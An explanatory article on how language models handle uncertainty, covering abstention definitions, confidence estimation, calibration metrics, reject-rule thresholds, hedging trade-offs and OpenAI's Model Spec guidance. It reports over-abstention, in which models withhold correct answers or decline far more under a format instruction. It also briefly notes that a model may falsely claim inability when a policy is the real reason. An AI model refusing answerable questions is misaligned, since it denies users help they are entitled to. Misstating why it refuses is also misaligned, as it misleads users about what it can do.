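# Answering, hedging or declining: what language models do when they are unsure

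## What can a model do when it is unsure, and how is its confidence measured?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them about medicine, tax, history and almost everything else. Some of the answers are false but usually read as smoothly as true ones, so a reader who cannot check an answer can rely only on the model's own signs of doubt.

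Suppose a user asks when Springfield's city hall opened. The model can answer plainly ("1913"). It can hedge, which means answering with words or a number that signal doubt, as in "probably 1913, though I'm not certain" or "1913, about 70% sure". It can decline ("I don't know"). Or it can ask which Springfield the user means, since many American towns share the name. Each option has a drawback. A plain answer that is wrong gives the user a false date with no warning. Declining withholds a useful answer if the model would have got it right, which researchers call over-abstention. A hedge leaves the user to decide how far to rely on the date, and a clarifying question requires another exchange before the user gets an answer. The best reply depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do.

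More than a billion people now use chatbots. If one in a thousand acts on a confident but false answer in a given week, that is more than a million people. A model cautious enough to prevent this may also decline to answer many more people who would have received a correct answer.

Researchers call declining to answer "abstention", but they define it in different ways. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in the survey *Know Your Limits*, define it as refusal to answer but treat it as a spectrum, on which a reply that disclaims knowledge and then offers a guess counts as partial abstention. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, a large collection of test questions, use a broader definition that also counts replies that express uncertainty or add caveats. For the same set of replies, this definition gives an abstention rate at least as high as a count of outright "I don't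 know"s. It is clearer to keep "abstention" for replies that give no answer and to count hedges separately.

### Not knowing and not telling

A chatbot may also decline a question it could answer, because the answer might do harm. Such safety refusals raise different issues. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) sorts refusals into these two categories. The "cannot" category covers missing information, missing skills, invalid premises and missing channels (a text-only model can't draw). The "should not" category includes, among other things, illegality, privacy and hazardous information. Both can apply at once, as when someone asks a text-only model for a graphic image.

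A model may refuse because it lacks the information or because it should not share it, and the wording may not show which. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built test questions to separate these reasons in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. One template asks how to find a target's phone number. If the target is fictional, there is no number to know, but if the target is real and sensitive, the number may well exist and the model should withhold it. Each version is paired with a nearly identical question that the model should answer, so that comparing the two separates the effect of the reason for refusing from that of the topic.

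Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, classify refusals of harmful requests by the reason given: lack of capacity, the provider's policy, ethics, or no reason at all. A refusal with no reason, such as "I can't help with that", leaves the user unsure whether the model doesn't know the answer or isn't allowed to give it. If it doesn't know, the user needs to look elsewhere, but if it isn't allowed to answer, explaining why they are asking might help. A stated reason may also be false, since a model can claim inability when a rule is what prevents it from answering.

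Wen and colleagues fit both kinds of refusal into one scheme with three perspectives: the query, the model and human values. The scheme gives a question *x* and a draft answer *y* three scores between 0 and 1: how answerable the question is, *a(x)*; how confident the model is in the draft, *c(x, y)*; and how well the question and draft accord with human values, *h(x, y)*. The system abstains entirely if any score is 0 and answers if all are 1. Otherwise, a rule chosen by the designer combines the scores into a degree of abstention. The human values score covers safety refusals and questions that treat the model as a person, such as "Can you promise to keep my secrets?" The other two scores cover uncertainty. Improving the model can raise *c* but not *a*, which depends only on the question.

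### Reasons for being unsure

A model may be unsure because it never learned the relevant fact. Training text mentions some people and events thousands of times and others hardly at all. *Know Your Limits* gives the example of the occupation of Christoph Schlingensief, a German director about whom a model may have learned little. Von Recum and colleagues mention historical details that are available in a national archive but absent from the training data.

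A model can also be wrong because a fact it learned has changed since its training data were collected. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, give the example of the footballer Lionel Messi. A model whose training ended before 2023 may still place him at Paris Saint-Germain, although he has moved to Inter Miami. Such errors are hard to spot because the model may have learned the old fact thoroughly, and its confidence need not drop when the fact changes.

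The question itself can also be the problem. It may be ambiguous, like the one about Springfield or "Who sings 'Now That We Found Love'?", a song that several acts have recorded. Kirichenko and colleagues distinguish this kind of unclear intent from missing context. Their example of missing context is a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give at a prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A question may also rest on a false premise, such as "Why did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for relativity?" He won it chiefly for explaining the photoelectric effect, so any reply that supplies a reason reinforces the mistake.

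Finally, some questions have no known answer, such as "What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050?" or whether an unproved mathematical conjecture is true. Unlike the question about the dog's dose, these can't be settled by more detail from the user.

Statisticians have an older division that cuts across this list. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, so more data can reduce it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance or noise in the thing itself, like the toss of a fair coin, and remains however much data is collected. Yang and colleagues note that the division has limits, and chatbot questions show one of them. Textbooks classify ambiguity as aleatoric, but a user can remove it with a single word ("Massachusetts").

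### Estimating internal confidence

A model's stated confidence is the certainty it expresses in its output. A tester can measure it by asking for a number or by grading the model's words. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes how a fixed rule or a second model might turn "I am not very sure" into 0.3. It also notes a weakness of this approach, which is that such phrases may reflect a style of talking the model picked up in training. Researchers therefore also estimate internal confidence, which is certainty inferred from the model's probabilities, its behaviour over repeated runs, or its inner workings. Whether stated and internal confidence agree is a separate question, called faithfulness. Four methods are common.

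**Token probabilities.** Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the probability of that exact string is their product, 0.36. This product shrinks as answers get longer, which would make every long answer look doubtful. The usual remedy is to average the logarithms of the probabilities, as one of the baselines in *A Calibrated Reflection Approach for Enhancing Confidence Estimation in LLMs* (2026) does. For the three tokens, that average corresponds to a probability of about 0.71 per token.

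The method takes almost no extra computation, but it mixes doubt about the fact with doubt about the phrasing. A model certain that the capital of France is Paris still splits its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem on multiple-choice questions by labelling the options with letters. Each answer is then a single letter, so the probabilities can be compared directly.

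For open questions, Kadavath and colleagues measure a model's confidence by asking it to judge its own answer. The model first writes an answer. The tester then presents the question again, with that answer as a proposal, and asks whether the proposal is (A) true or (B) false. The probability that the model gives to "(A)" is the estimate, which they call P(True). In a variant, the model first sees five of its own answers to the question, so that it can compare the proposal with alternatives. P(True) counts as internal confidence because the tester reads a probability that the user never sees, whereas a reply of "80%" to the question "How sure are you?" is stated confidence.

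**Agreement across repeated samples.** Chatbots normally pick each token partly at random, so the same question can draw different answers on different runs. The share of runs that agree is a measure of confidence. Counting agreement is easy for numbers and harder for sentences, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with this by grouping answers according to meaning. They sample several answers, usually ten. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, a judgement that they leave to a language model or to a smaller program built for the purpose. Then they compute the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of spread:

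*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

where *p* is the share of probability that falls in each group; a simpler version uses the share of answers. One of their examples is the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, which a model sometimes gives correctly as KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly as KRAS G12D. If eight of ten samples named the first and two the second, the entropy would be about 0.50 (with natural logarithms). Ten answers with one meaning give 0, however differently the model words them. A count that treated ten wordings as ten answers would give 2.30, the maximum, and would report total confusion where there was none.

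Grouping can separate answers that should count as the same. "1 October 1998" implies "1998" but not the other way round, so the two go into different groups even when the day is irrelevant. A more serious problem is that checking for agreement catches wrong answers only if they vary between runs. A model that has learned a popular misconception repeats it on every run, so its entropy is as low as that of a model repeating the truth. Varied answers don't always indicate ignorance, either. Yang and colleagues point out that a model asked for jokes shouldn't tell the same one every time.

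**A classifier on activations.** As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, use these to build a probe, a classifier that predicts whether the model will answer a question correctly. They record the activations after the last token of each of thousands of trivia questions, before the model has written anything, then let it answer and mark each answer right or wrong. They subtract the average of the activations that preceded wrong answers from the average of those that preceded right ones, which gives a direction in the space of activations. A new question's score is how far its activations lie along that direction from the midpoint of the two averages. The raw score is not a probability, but it ranks questions by how likely the model is to answer them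 correctly.

Probes come in other forms. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) applies one at the answer's tokens, using logistic regression, a standard method that does yield probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues add an extra output to the model and retrain the whole model to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know". They sample 30 answers to each training question. If 20 are right, they add the question to the training data 20 times labelled "I know" and 10 times labelled "I don't know", which pushes the prediction towards two thirds.

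These methods need different degrees of access to the model. People who use a commercial model over the internet can't see its activations and often can't see its token probabilities, so they may have only repeated sampling and stated confidence to work with. Repeated sampling multiplies the cost of every question. The methods also measure different things, so they can give different results for the same answer, and none of them can be treated as the measure of the model's "real" confidence.

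### Scoring confidence against the truth

A confidence score should have two properties, whatever its source. Calibration means that scores match how often the model is right, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Discrimination means that right answers get higher scores than wrong ones, whatever the average score. People sometimes also use "calibration" for agreement between stated and internal confidence, but *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it only for comparing confidence with correctness, which is less confusing.

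Here are ten invented answers, six of them right. The last column is for the Brier score.

| Answer | Confidence | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | right | 0.01 |
| 2 | 90% | right | 0.01 |
| 3 | 90% | right | 0.01 |
| 4 | 90% | wrong | 0.81 |
| 5 | 60% | right | 0.16 |
| 6 | 60% | right | 0.16 |
| 7 | 60% | right | 0.16 |
| 8 | 60% | wrong | 0.36 |
| 9 | 20% | wrong | 0.04 |
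| 10 | 20% | wrong | 0.04 |

*Expected calibration error*, or calibration error, measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, with zero being perfect. To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and average the bins' gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Suppose a model gives ten answers. It is right on three of the four it gives at 90% confidence, a gap of 15 points. It is also right on three of the four at 60%, where it is underconfident by 15 points. It is wrong on both answers at 20%, a gap of 20 points. The weighted average is 0.4 × 15 + 0.4 × 15 + 0.2 × 20 = 16 points, or 0.16.

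The choice of bins matters more than one might like. With all ten answers in a single bin, mean confidence is 64% and accuracy 60%, and the error falls to 0.04, because the overconfidence at the top and the underconfidence in the middle cancel out. (Ten answers are also far too few for a real test; luck alone could open gaps of this size.)

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It needs no bins. The squared errors in the table add up to 1.76, so the score is 0.176. Lower is better, and a model that gave 50% every time would score 0.25. Squaring gives more weight to confident mistakes, and answer 4 alone accounts for nearly half the total.

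*AUROC*, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 15 of them and the two tie in 6, so AUROC is (15 + 6 × 0.5) / 24 = 0.75. Perfect ranking scores 1 and random ranking scores 0.5.

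A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and gives every answer 60% confidence has zero calibration error, but its scores are useless for finding the 40 mistakes because they are all the same. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) both use a constant score of this kind to show that calibration does not guarantee discrimination. Discrimination does not guarantee calibration either, since halving every confidence in the table would keep the answers in the same order but make the numbers far too low.

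| Confidence on the same ten answers | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the first table | 0.16 | 0.176 | 0.75 |
| 60% every time | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| Every confidence halved | 0.32 | 0.269 | 0.75 |

By calibration error alone, the constant score wins. The Brier score puts it behind the original, because that score takes in both properties. A standard formula, the Murphy decomposition, which *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) applies to several confidence signals, pulls them apart:

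Brier score = reliability error − resolution + base uncertainty

Reliability error is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over the groups. Resolution measures how far each group's accuracy is from the overall accuracy. Base uncertainty depends only on the share of right answers, and with six in ten right it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. For the first table, the sum is 0.026 − 0.090 + 0.240 = 0.176. The constant score has no reliability error and no resolution, so its sum is 0.240.

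Giving the same confidence every time is a more serious fault than halving the scores. Someone with enough marked answers can correct the halved scores by doubling them, but no formula can correct the constant score, because it would turn "60%" into the same number every time. The difference matters when the model may decline to answer. If the model in the first table withholds its two answers at 20%, it answers eight questions out of ten (its *coverage* is 80%) and gets six right, so its accuracy rises from 60% to 75%. The scores of a model that gives "60%" every time don't show which answers to withhold, and dropping two at random would leave its expected accuracy at 60%.

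## When is it better to answer, hedge or decline?

A model whose confidence separates right answers from wrong ones can raise its accuracy by withholding the answers it is less sure of. Someone still has to decide how unsure the model must be before it withholds an answer. The standard approach is to assign a value to each outcome and choose the reply with the highest average value.

### The reject rule

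In 1970 C. K. Chow published an optimal rule for pattern-recognition systems, which sort inputs such as images into classes, for the case where the system may also refuse to classify. The rule carries over to questions and answers. Suppose a right answer is worth +1, a wrong answer −λ (lambda, a penalty that the designer chooses) and declining 0. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it is worth on average

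*p* − λ(1 − *p*) = *p*(1 + λ) − λ

Declining is worth 0, so answering is better only when

*p* > λ / (1 + λ)

This is the answer threshold. The last column below shows what a plain answer is worth to a model that is 80% sure.

| Penalty λ | Answer threshold | Value of answering at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | +0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −1.0 |

With no penalty the threshold is 0, and even a wild guess is never worse than declining.

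Papers write this rule on different scales. In *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), a mistake loses 1 point and declining loses *c*, so the system should decline when its best option has a probability of 1 − *c* or less. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and *t* for declining, so the threshold is *t*. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for declining, so the threshold is τ. A penalty of 3 is the same as *c* = 0.25, *t* = 0.75 or τ = 0.75. These scales are interchangeable because adding a constant to every payoff, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change which choice is best.

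The right penalty for a mistake depends on the question. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of an elevator. They also discuss a score that gives −1 for every mistake, which sets the threshold for answering at 50% in both cases. Declining can also leave a person worse off if they have no other source of help. If declining scores −1 instead of 0 and λ is still 3, the threshold falls from 75% to 50%.

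The rule also assumes that *p* is accurate. Suppose a model is right on only 75% of the answers it gives at 90% confidence. With λ = 5 the threshold is 0.83, so the model gives all of these answers and loses an average of 0.5 on each. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of input. The equivalent for a chatbot might be a higher threshold on subjects where it is known to be overconfident.

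### Hedging as a third option

A hedge reduces the value of a right answer and the damage from a wrong one. With λ still at 3, a hedged right answer might be worth 0.7 and a hedged wrong one −1. These values would result if the user checked every hedged answer, lost 0.3 in time and effort on each check, and missed about 23% of mistakes, losing the full 3 on each one missed.

A hedged answer is worth 0.7*p* − (1 − *p*) = 1.7*p* − 1 on average, which is above 0 when *p* exceeds about 0.59. A plain answer is worth 4*p* − 3 on average, which is more than the hedged answer when *p* exceeds about 0.87. So the model should decline when *p* is below about 0.59, hedge when it is between 0.59 and 0.87, and answer plainly above that.

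Now suppose checking is harder, so that it takes 0.8 off the value of an answer and misses 40% of mistakes. A hedged right answer is then worth 0.2 and a hedged wrong one −2. Hedging beats declining only when the chance of being right is above 0.91, but a plain answer beats hedging whenever that chance is above 0.56, so hedging is never the best choice.

| Probability of being right | Plain answer | Hedge, easy check (0.7, −1) | Hedge, hard check (0.2, −2) | Best reply, easy check | Best reply, hard check |
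|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | −0.15 | −0.90 | decline | decline |
| 70% | −0.20 | +0.19 | −0.46 | hedge | decline |
| 80% | +0.20 | +0.36 | −0.24 | hedge | plain answer |
| 95% | +0.80 | +0.62 | +0.09 | plain answer | plain answer |

The order of outcomes is the same in both cases: a plain right answer is best, then a hedged right answer, declining, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. This order doesn't settle whether a model should hedge at 70% confidence, because that depends on the sizes of the payoffs. The same is true when the only choices are to answer or decline. OpenAI has published a ranking that puts a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, which Kalai and colleagues call "vague". That ranking fits any penalty above zero for a wrong answer, and therefore any confidence threshold for answering between 0 and 1.

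A hedge can be the best choice only if its loss when wrong, divided by its gain when right, is less than λ, which is 3 here. For the easy check, the ratio is 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4, so hedging is best over some range. For the hard check, the ratio is 2 / 0.2 = 10, so hedging is never best.

Some teachers already mark students this way. Gardner-Medwin, in *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science*, describes a scheme from University College London in which students attach a confidence level of 1, 2 or 3 to each answer. A right answer earns that many marks, and a wrong one earns 0, −2 or −6. Level 1 is the best choice when the chance of being right is below 67%, level 2 between 67% and 80%, and level 3 above 80%. A wrong answer at level 1 loses no marks, so a student never gains by leaving a blank, whereas a chatbot's tentative mistake can still mislead someone. *Using certainty-based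 marking*, a guide from the widely used teaching platform Moodle, explains that the scheme avoids words like "sure" because people understand them differently. Chatbots mostly hedge in such words, so the same hedge may lead one user to check the answer and another to rely on it.

### Discrimination and the price of caution

Two perfectly calibrated models could each get 60 of 100 questions right but differ in their confidence. Model A assigns 60% confidence to every answer. Model B assigns 90% confidence to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% to the other 50, of which 15 are right.

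With λ = 3 the threshold is 0.75, and Model A scores best by declining everything, because answering all 100 questions would score 60 − 3 × 40 = −60. Model B answers the 50 questions it is confident about and scores 45 − 3 × 5 = 30. Compared with answering everything, Model B gives up 15 right answers to avoid 35 errors, or about 0.4 right answers for each error avoided. Model A gives up 60 right answers to avoid 40 errors, or 1.5 for each. That is more than three times Model B's rate, although both models would get 60 questions right if they answered everything.

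A graph of error against coverage shows this trade-off at every confidence threshold. El-Yaniv and Waiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, developed the theory of such trade-offs for classifiers that may reject an input. They measure error only on the inputs the system accepts, so here error is the share of given answers that are wrong. As the threshold rises, coverage falls, and error falls too if the confidence scores are any good. The curve is ideal when a model ranks all its right answers above all its wrong ones. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure real systems by their distance from this ideal.

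| Share of questions answered | Error, Model A | Error, Model B | Error, perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 75% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% | 10% | 0% |

The penalty determines which of the possible points on the curve to choose. The threshold applies to each answer separately, not to the model's overall accuracy. With a threshold of 0.75, if Model B answers ten more questions from its doubtful half, it gets 48 of 60 right. Its overall accuracy is 80%, which is still above the threshold, but its score drops from 30 to 12 because each of the ten had only a 30% chance of being right.

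El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that guaranteeing no errors can require a linear classifier, a simple and common type, to reject every input. This is a worst case, and they also find conditions under which a classifier can meet the guarantee and still answer a useful share of inputs. But because the worst case is possible, nobody can promise in general that a little more caution will remove the last few errors.

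Better calibration doesn't usually improve the curve. Most recalibration methods stretch or shrink the scores without changing their order, so the model would withhold the same answers at any given coverage. Rabanser and Papernot find that such methods barely narrow the gap to the ideal, and that narrowing it requires scores that rank the answers differently. Calibration still matters for applying the reject rule, because a threshold of 0.75 won't work as intended if answers scored 0.75 are right only half the time.

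A better confidence signal can improve the curve without any change to the model. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares two signals from Qwen-7B, a small open model, on science questions. When the researchers ranked answers by average token log-probability, the model could answer only 0.9% of the questions while keeping errors to 10%. When they ranked answers by the model's own verification instead, it could answer 46.3%. On a test built around popular misconceptions, the gain was modest, and summing the log-probabilities worked better than self-verification.

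A company can also cut a model's errors just by making it decline more often, without improving the trade-off between errors and questions answered. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares error rates at matched coverage, where both systems answer the same share of questions, to check whether a method improves that trade-off.

### Removing errors or marking them

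In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (May 2026), Yona, Geva and Matias, researchers at Google and Tel Aviv University, use this trade-off to argue for hedging. They consider factual questions that a model answers from memory. They argue that models have become more accurate on such questions mainly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at recognising which facts they don't know. They suspect that recognising this is inherently hard. If so, a model that declines often enough to avoid errors will also withhold a lot of correct information, a loss they call the "utility tax".

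To measure the loss, they simulated 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong. They drew confidence scores for the right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, then calibrated the scores almost perfectly so that poor discrimination was the only obstacle. The AUROC was 0.71. Raising the confidence threshold until errors fell from 25% to 5% meant withholding 52% of the right answers.

These error rates are shares of all questions, including the ones the model declines. Out of 100 questions, the model starts with 75 right and 25 wrong. After the cut it gives 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones and declines the other 59. About 12% of the answers that a user actually sees are therefore still wrong. Getting that figure down to 5% would be far more expensive: with the same two distributions, the model would have to withhold about 97% of its right answers. (That result depends heavily on the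 shape of the distributions near the top, which is an assumption of the simulation.)

Whether caution is worth losing half the right answers depends on λ, the penalty for a wrong answer. With λ = 3, answering all 100 questions scores 75 − 75 = 0, while the cautious version scores 36 − 15 = 21. With λ = 1, answering them all scores 50 and the cautious version scores 31. The cautious version scores higher whenever a mistake does more than about twice as much harm as a right answer does good.

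A model that declines when unsure withholds some right answers, but it withholds fewer as it gets better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Yona and colleagues estimate that it withholds about 28% of its right answers when its AUROC, a measure of this ability, is 0.85, and under 5% only when its AUROC is 0.95 or above. They find that published values for realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. They acknowledge the opposing view that models already represent the truth internally and researchers just need better probes to read it, but they doubt that this holds for the enormous number of rarely mentioned facts. If it does hold, models could decline without withholding many right answers, and they would have less need to hedge because few answers would still be uncertain.

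They propose instead to reserve the word "hallucination" for errors that the model states with confidence. If a model has 60% confidence in each answer in a group, and 60% of them are right, it can avoid the errors only by declining the whole group, which also loses the right answers. If it hedges, it keeps the right answers, and each wrong one becomes what they call a hypothesis. They compare this to the way patients trust a doctor who distinguishes a firm diagnosis from a suspicion. They also think accurate hedging is more achievable than eliminating errors, because a hedge only has to match the model's internal confidence, not the facts about the world.

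The payoffs suggest that this framing only eases the conflict between trust and usefulness, which the paper says "dissolves". With λ = 3 and the easy check, hedging an answer with a 60% chance of being right is worth 0.02, hardly better than declining. With the hard check, it is worth −0.68. Calling a wrong answer a hypothesis doesn't change what happens to the person who relies on it, so the case for hedging depends on users being able to check the answer.

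Hedging doesn't make up for poor discrimination, either. With the easy check, Model A should hedge all 100 answers, for a score of 2. Model B should answer its confident half plainly and decline the rest, for a score of 30. Yona and colleagues agree that hedges give the user no information about any particular answer if a model hedges everything. They also accept that hedging can't help when a model is confident but wrong, and that only more knowledge will fix those mistakes.

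The hedges that models produce unprompted fall far short of what the argument requires. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, and that 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge. With λ = 3 and the easy check, a hedged answer in that test is worth −0.39 on average and an unhedged one −0.61. If the model had to handle every question in a group the same way, it would do better to decline the questions it hedged on and hedge on the ones it answered plainly.

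### When nobody can use the hedge

A hedge is useful because someone can read it and act differently. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, often has to either act or not. If it deletes the wrong file, a note that it was only 70% sure doesn't restore the file. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) tests models on decisions like this. In one question, the model reads about a case and must give both the probability of a harmful event and a decision, INTERVENE or HOLD. Intervening brings a stated loss, while holding brings a loss only if the event happens. If intervening loses 20 and would prevent a loss of 100, the model should intervene whenever the probability is above 20%. The probability matters only for deciding which side of that threshold the case falls on. The model also has no neutral way to decline, since holding is itself a choice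 that can lead to a loss.

An agent can often reduce its doubt before acting, for example by searching the web. Suppose a search lowers the score by 0.2 and always finds the right answer. With λ = 3, searching is worth 0.8, so the model should answer from memory only if it is more than 95% sure. If the search finds the right answer only 90% of the time, its value falls to 0.4 and the threshold to 85%. Yona and colleagues argue that tools make it more important for a model to know how sure it is, because it must decide when to search and whether to believe what it finds. Their argument is convincing when searches are slow, expensive or unreliable. When searches are cheap and reliable, a model that always searches loses very little, at most 0.2 per question in the first case above.

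Software that reads a model's output has a similar problem. A program that expects a year may fail on "probably 1913", or keep the number and drop the "probably". The developer can have the model report its confidence in a separate field, but the program then needs a threshold for acting on it. Alternatively, the developer can give the model the threshold and let it decide whether to answer.

Current evidence suggests that models follow such instructions poorly. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, says that to follow a threshold, a model must have the option to decline, have a usable estimate of its probability of being right, and apply the threshold to that probability. He tested 12 versions of small open models. At a stated threshold of 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that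 line in place, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share by less than one percentage point, so the format affected the models' replies far more than the threshold did. Larger models may do better. By Moon's account, the four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested did decline more as the threshold rose, although at 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored lower than they would have by declining every question.

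A developer can instead apply the threshold outside the model. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models the penalty for a wrong answer. On very hard questions, the models kept answering almost regardless of the penalty's size. The researchers then applied the reject rule to the models' stated confidence. With penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. All ten models improved, but none reached 0, the score for declining every question, because their stated confidence far exceeded their accuracy.

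Recalibrating the confidence scores first can help, but the correction may not carry over to new questions. Moon recalibrated P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true, on one set of trivia questions and applied the threshold to another set. With the threshold at 0.75, the result was worse than giving the models the option to answer "I abstain".

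## What do AI companies tell their models to do?

A developer who applies the reject rule to a model's output can choose the penalty for a wrong answer, but a chatbot user can't, because the company has already trained the model to hedge or decline more or less readily. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that leading AI developers around the world have begun to publish model specs, documents that set out how their models should behave, with little independent guidance on how to write them.

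OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released the first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024. The company said in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) that it wanted people to be able to understand and discuss the choices involved. The draft ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The version of 27 October 2025 keeps this ranking and has a section headed "Express uncertainty" with eight worked examples.

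OpenAI has revised its Model Spec since October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the revision of 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the whole spec around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's summary, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old and judged the two similar in philosophy and in practice. The October 2025 wording is therefore a fair guide to OpenAI's general approach, but individual rules may have changed.

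### When doubt is worth mentioning

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to express uncertainty whenever that uncertainty would, or should, affect what the user does. The model should consider how unsure it is and how much harm a wrong answer could do, from mild embarrassment to serious injury.

A simple calculation shows why both matter. Suppose a user who sees a warning checks the answer, and the check takes *k* minutes and always catches a mistake. If a mistake would cost *L* minutes and the answer has probability *p* of being right, checking is worthwhile when

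(1 − *p*)*L* > *k*

Suppose a model's answer is 95% likely to be right and takes five minutes to check. If the answer is a film's release date and a mistake would waste ten minutes, checking saves half a minute on average, so it isn't worth it. If the answer is a drug dose and a mistake would mean a week of illness, or about 10,000 minutes, checking saves about 500 minutes on average. Both answers are equally likely to be right, but the model needs to mention uncertainty only about the dose.

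The words "or should" cover users who would ignore a warning. Someone in a hurry might take the dose whatever the model wrote, but under OpenAI's test the model should still give a warning, because the warning should change what they do.

The test also requires the model to guess who the user is and what they will do with the answer. A novelist and a nurse can ask about the same dose in the same words, but only the nurse will give it to a patient. OpenAI asks for more caution when the stakes are high but doesn't quantify the stakes or the doubt, and its ranking of outcomes is consistent with almost any threshold.

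A model can sometimes resolve its doubt instead of reporting it. OpenAI wants models to use reasoning and tools to become more certain where they can, and gives the example of a question about Paraguay's population. The approved reply searches the web and gives an estimate of 6,972,807 for January 2025. The rejected one gives 6,109,644, from the 2022 census, as the current figure. OpenAI comments that the model's knowledge is probably out of date. But the two figures differ by 14%, far too much for two or three years of growth, so the sources must also disagree about the population. Neither reply mentions this disagreement, as a careful one would.

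In its spec, OpenAI also tells the model to leave out a detail if the model is unsure of it and the answer doesn't need it. This makes the model's caution hard to see. If a biography omits a doubtful birth year, a tester who counts only hedges and refusals would miss the omission, and a user who wanted the year wouldn't learn that the model had a guess.

### Everyday words

By default, OpenAI wants the model to express doubt in conversational language and to avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless a user or developer asks for them. The model can say "I don't know" or "I'm not sure" when it has no leading guess, and "I think" or "It might be" when it has a guess with a "decent likelihood" of being wrong. It can also give the reason for its doubt when that could matter, as in "If my information is up to date".

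These phrases read naturally, and the last kind also shows the user what to check. But OpenAI doesn't say how likely an answer must be for "I think" to fit. A model could use the phrase both for answers with a 55% chance of being right and for those with an 85% chance, and a user couldn't tell them apart. The Moodle guide to certainty-based marking, by contrast, avoids such words.

For uncertain quantities, OpenAI asks its models to use round numbers, words like "about", or a range. In one example, the question is how many species of megafauna (large animals) went extinct in the last ice age. OpenAI accepts "over 100" and "100-150" but rejects "127" as more precise than the evidence allows. Its approved answer for Paraguay's population looks like a slip by that standard, because it combines "approximately" with seven exact digits. A range also leaves the model's confidence unclear, since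 "100-150" could mean that the model is almost certain the number lies in between, or only that it thinks this more likely than not.

On one question, whether the model is conscious, OpenAI specifies how much doubt to express. If a user asks, the model should not confidently claim or deny it, and the approved reply describes the model as "quite uncertain". OpenAI calls this a practical default that it believes reflects the scientific consensus. Because the hedge comes from company policy, it is not evidence of the model's internal confidence.

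### What the worked cases reward

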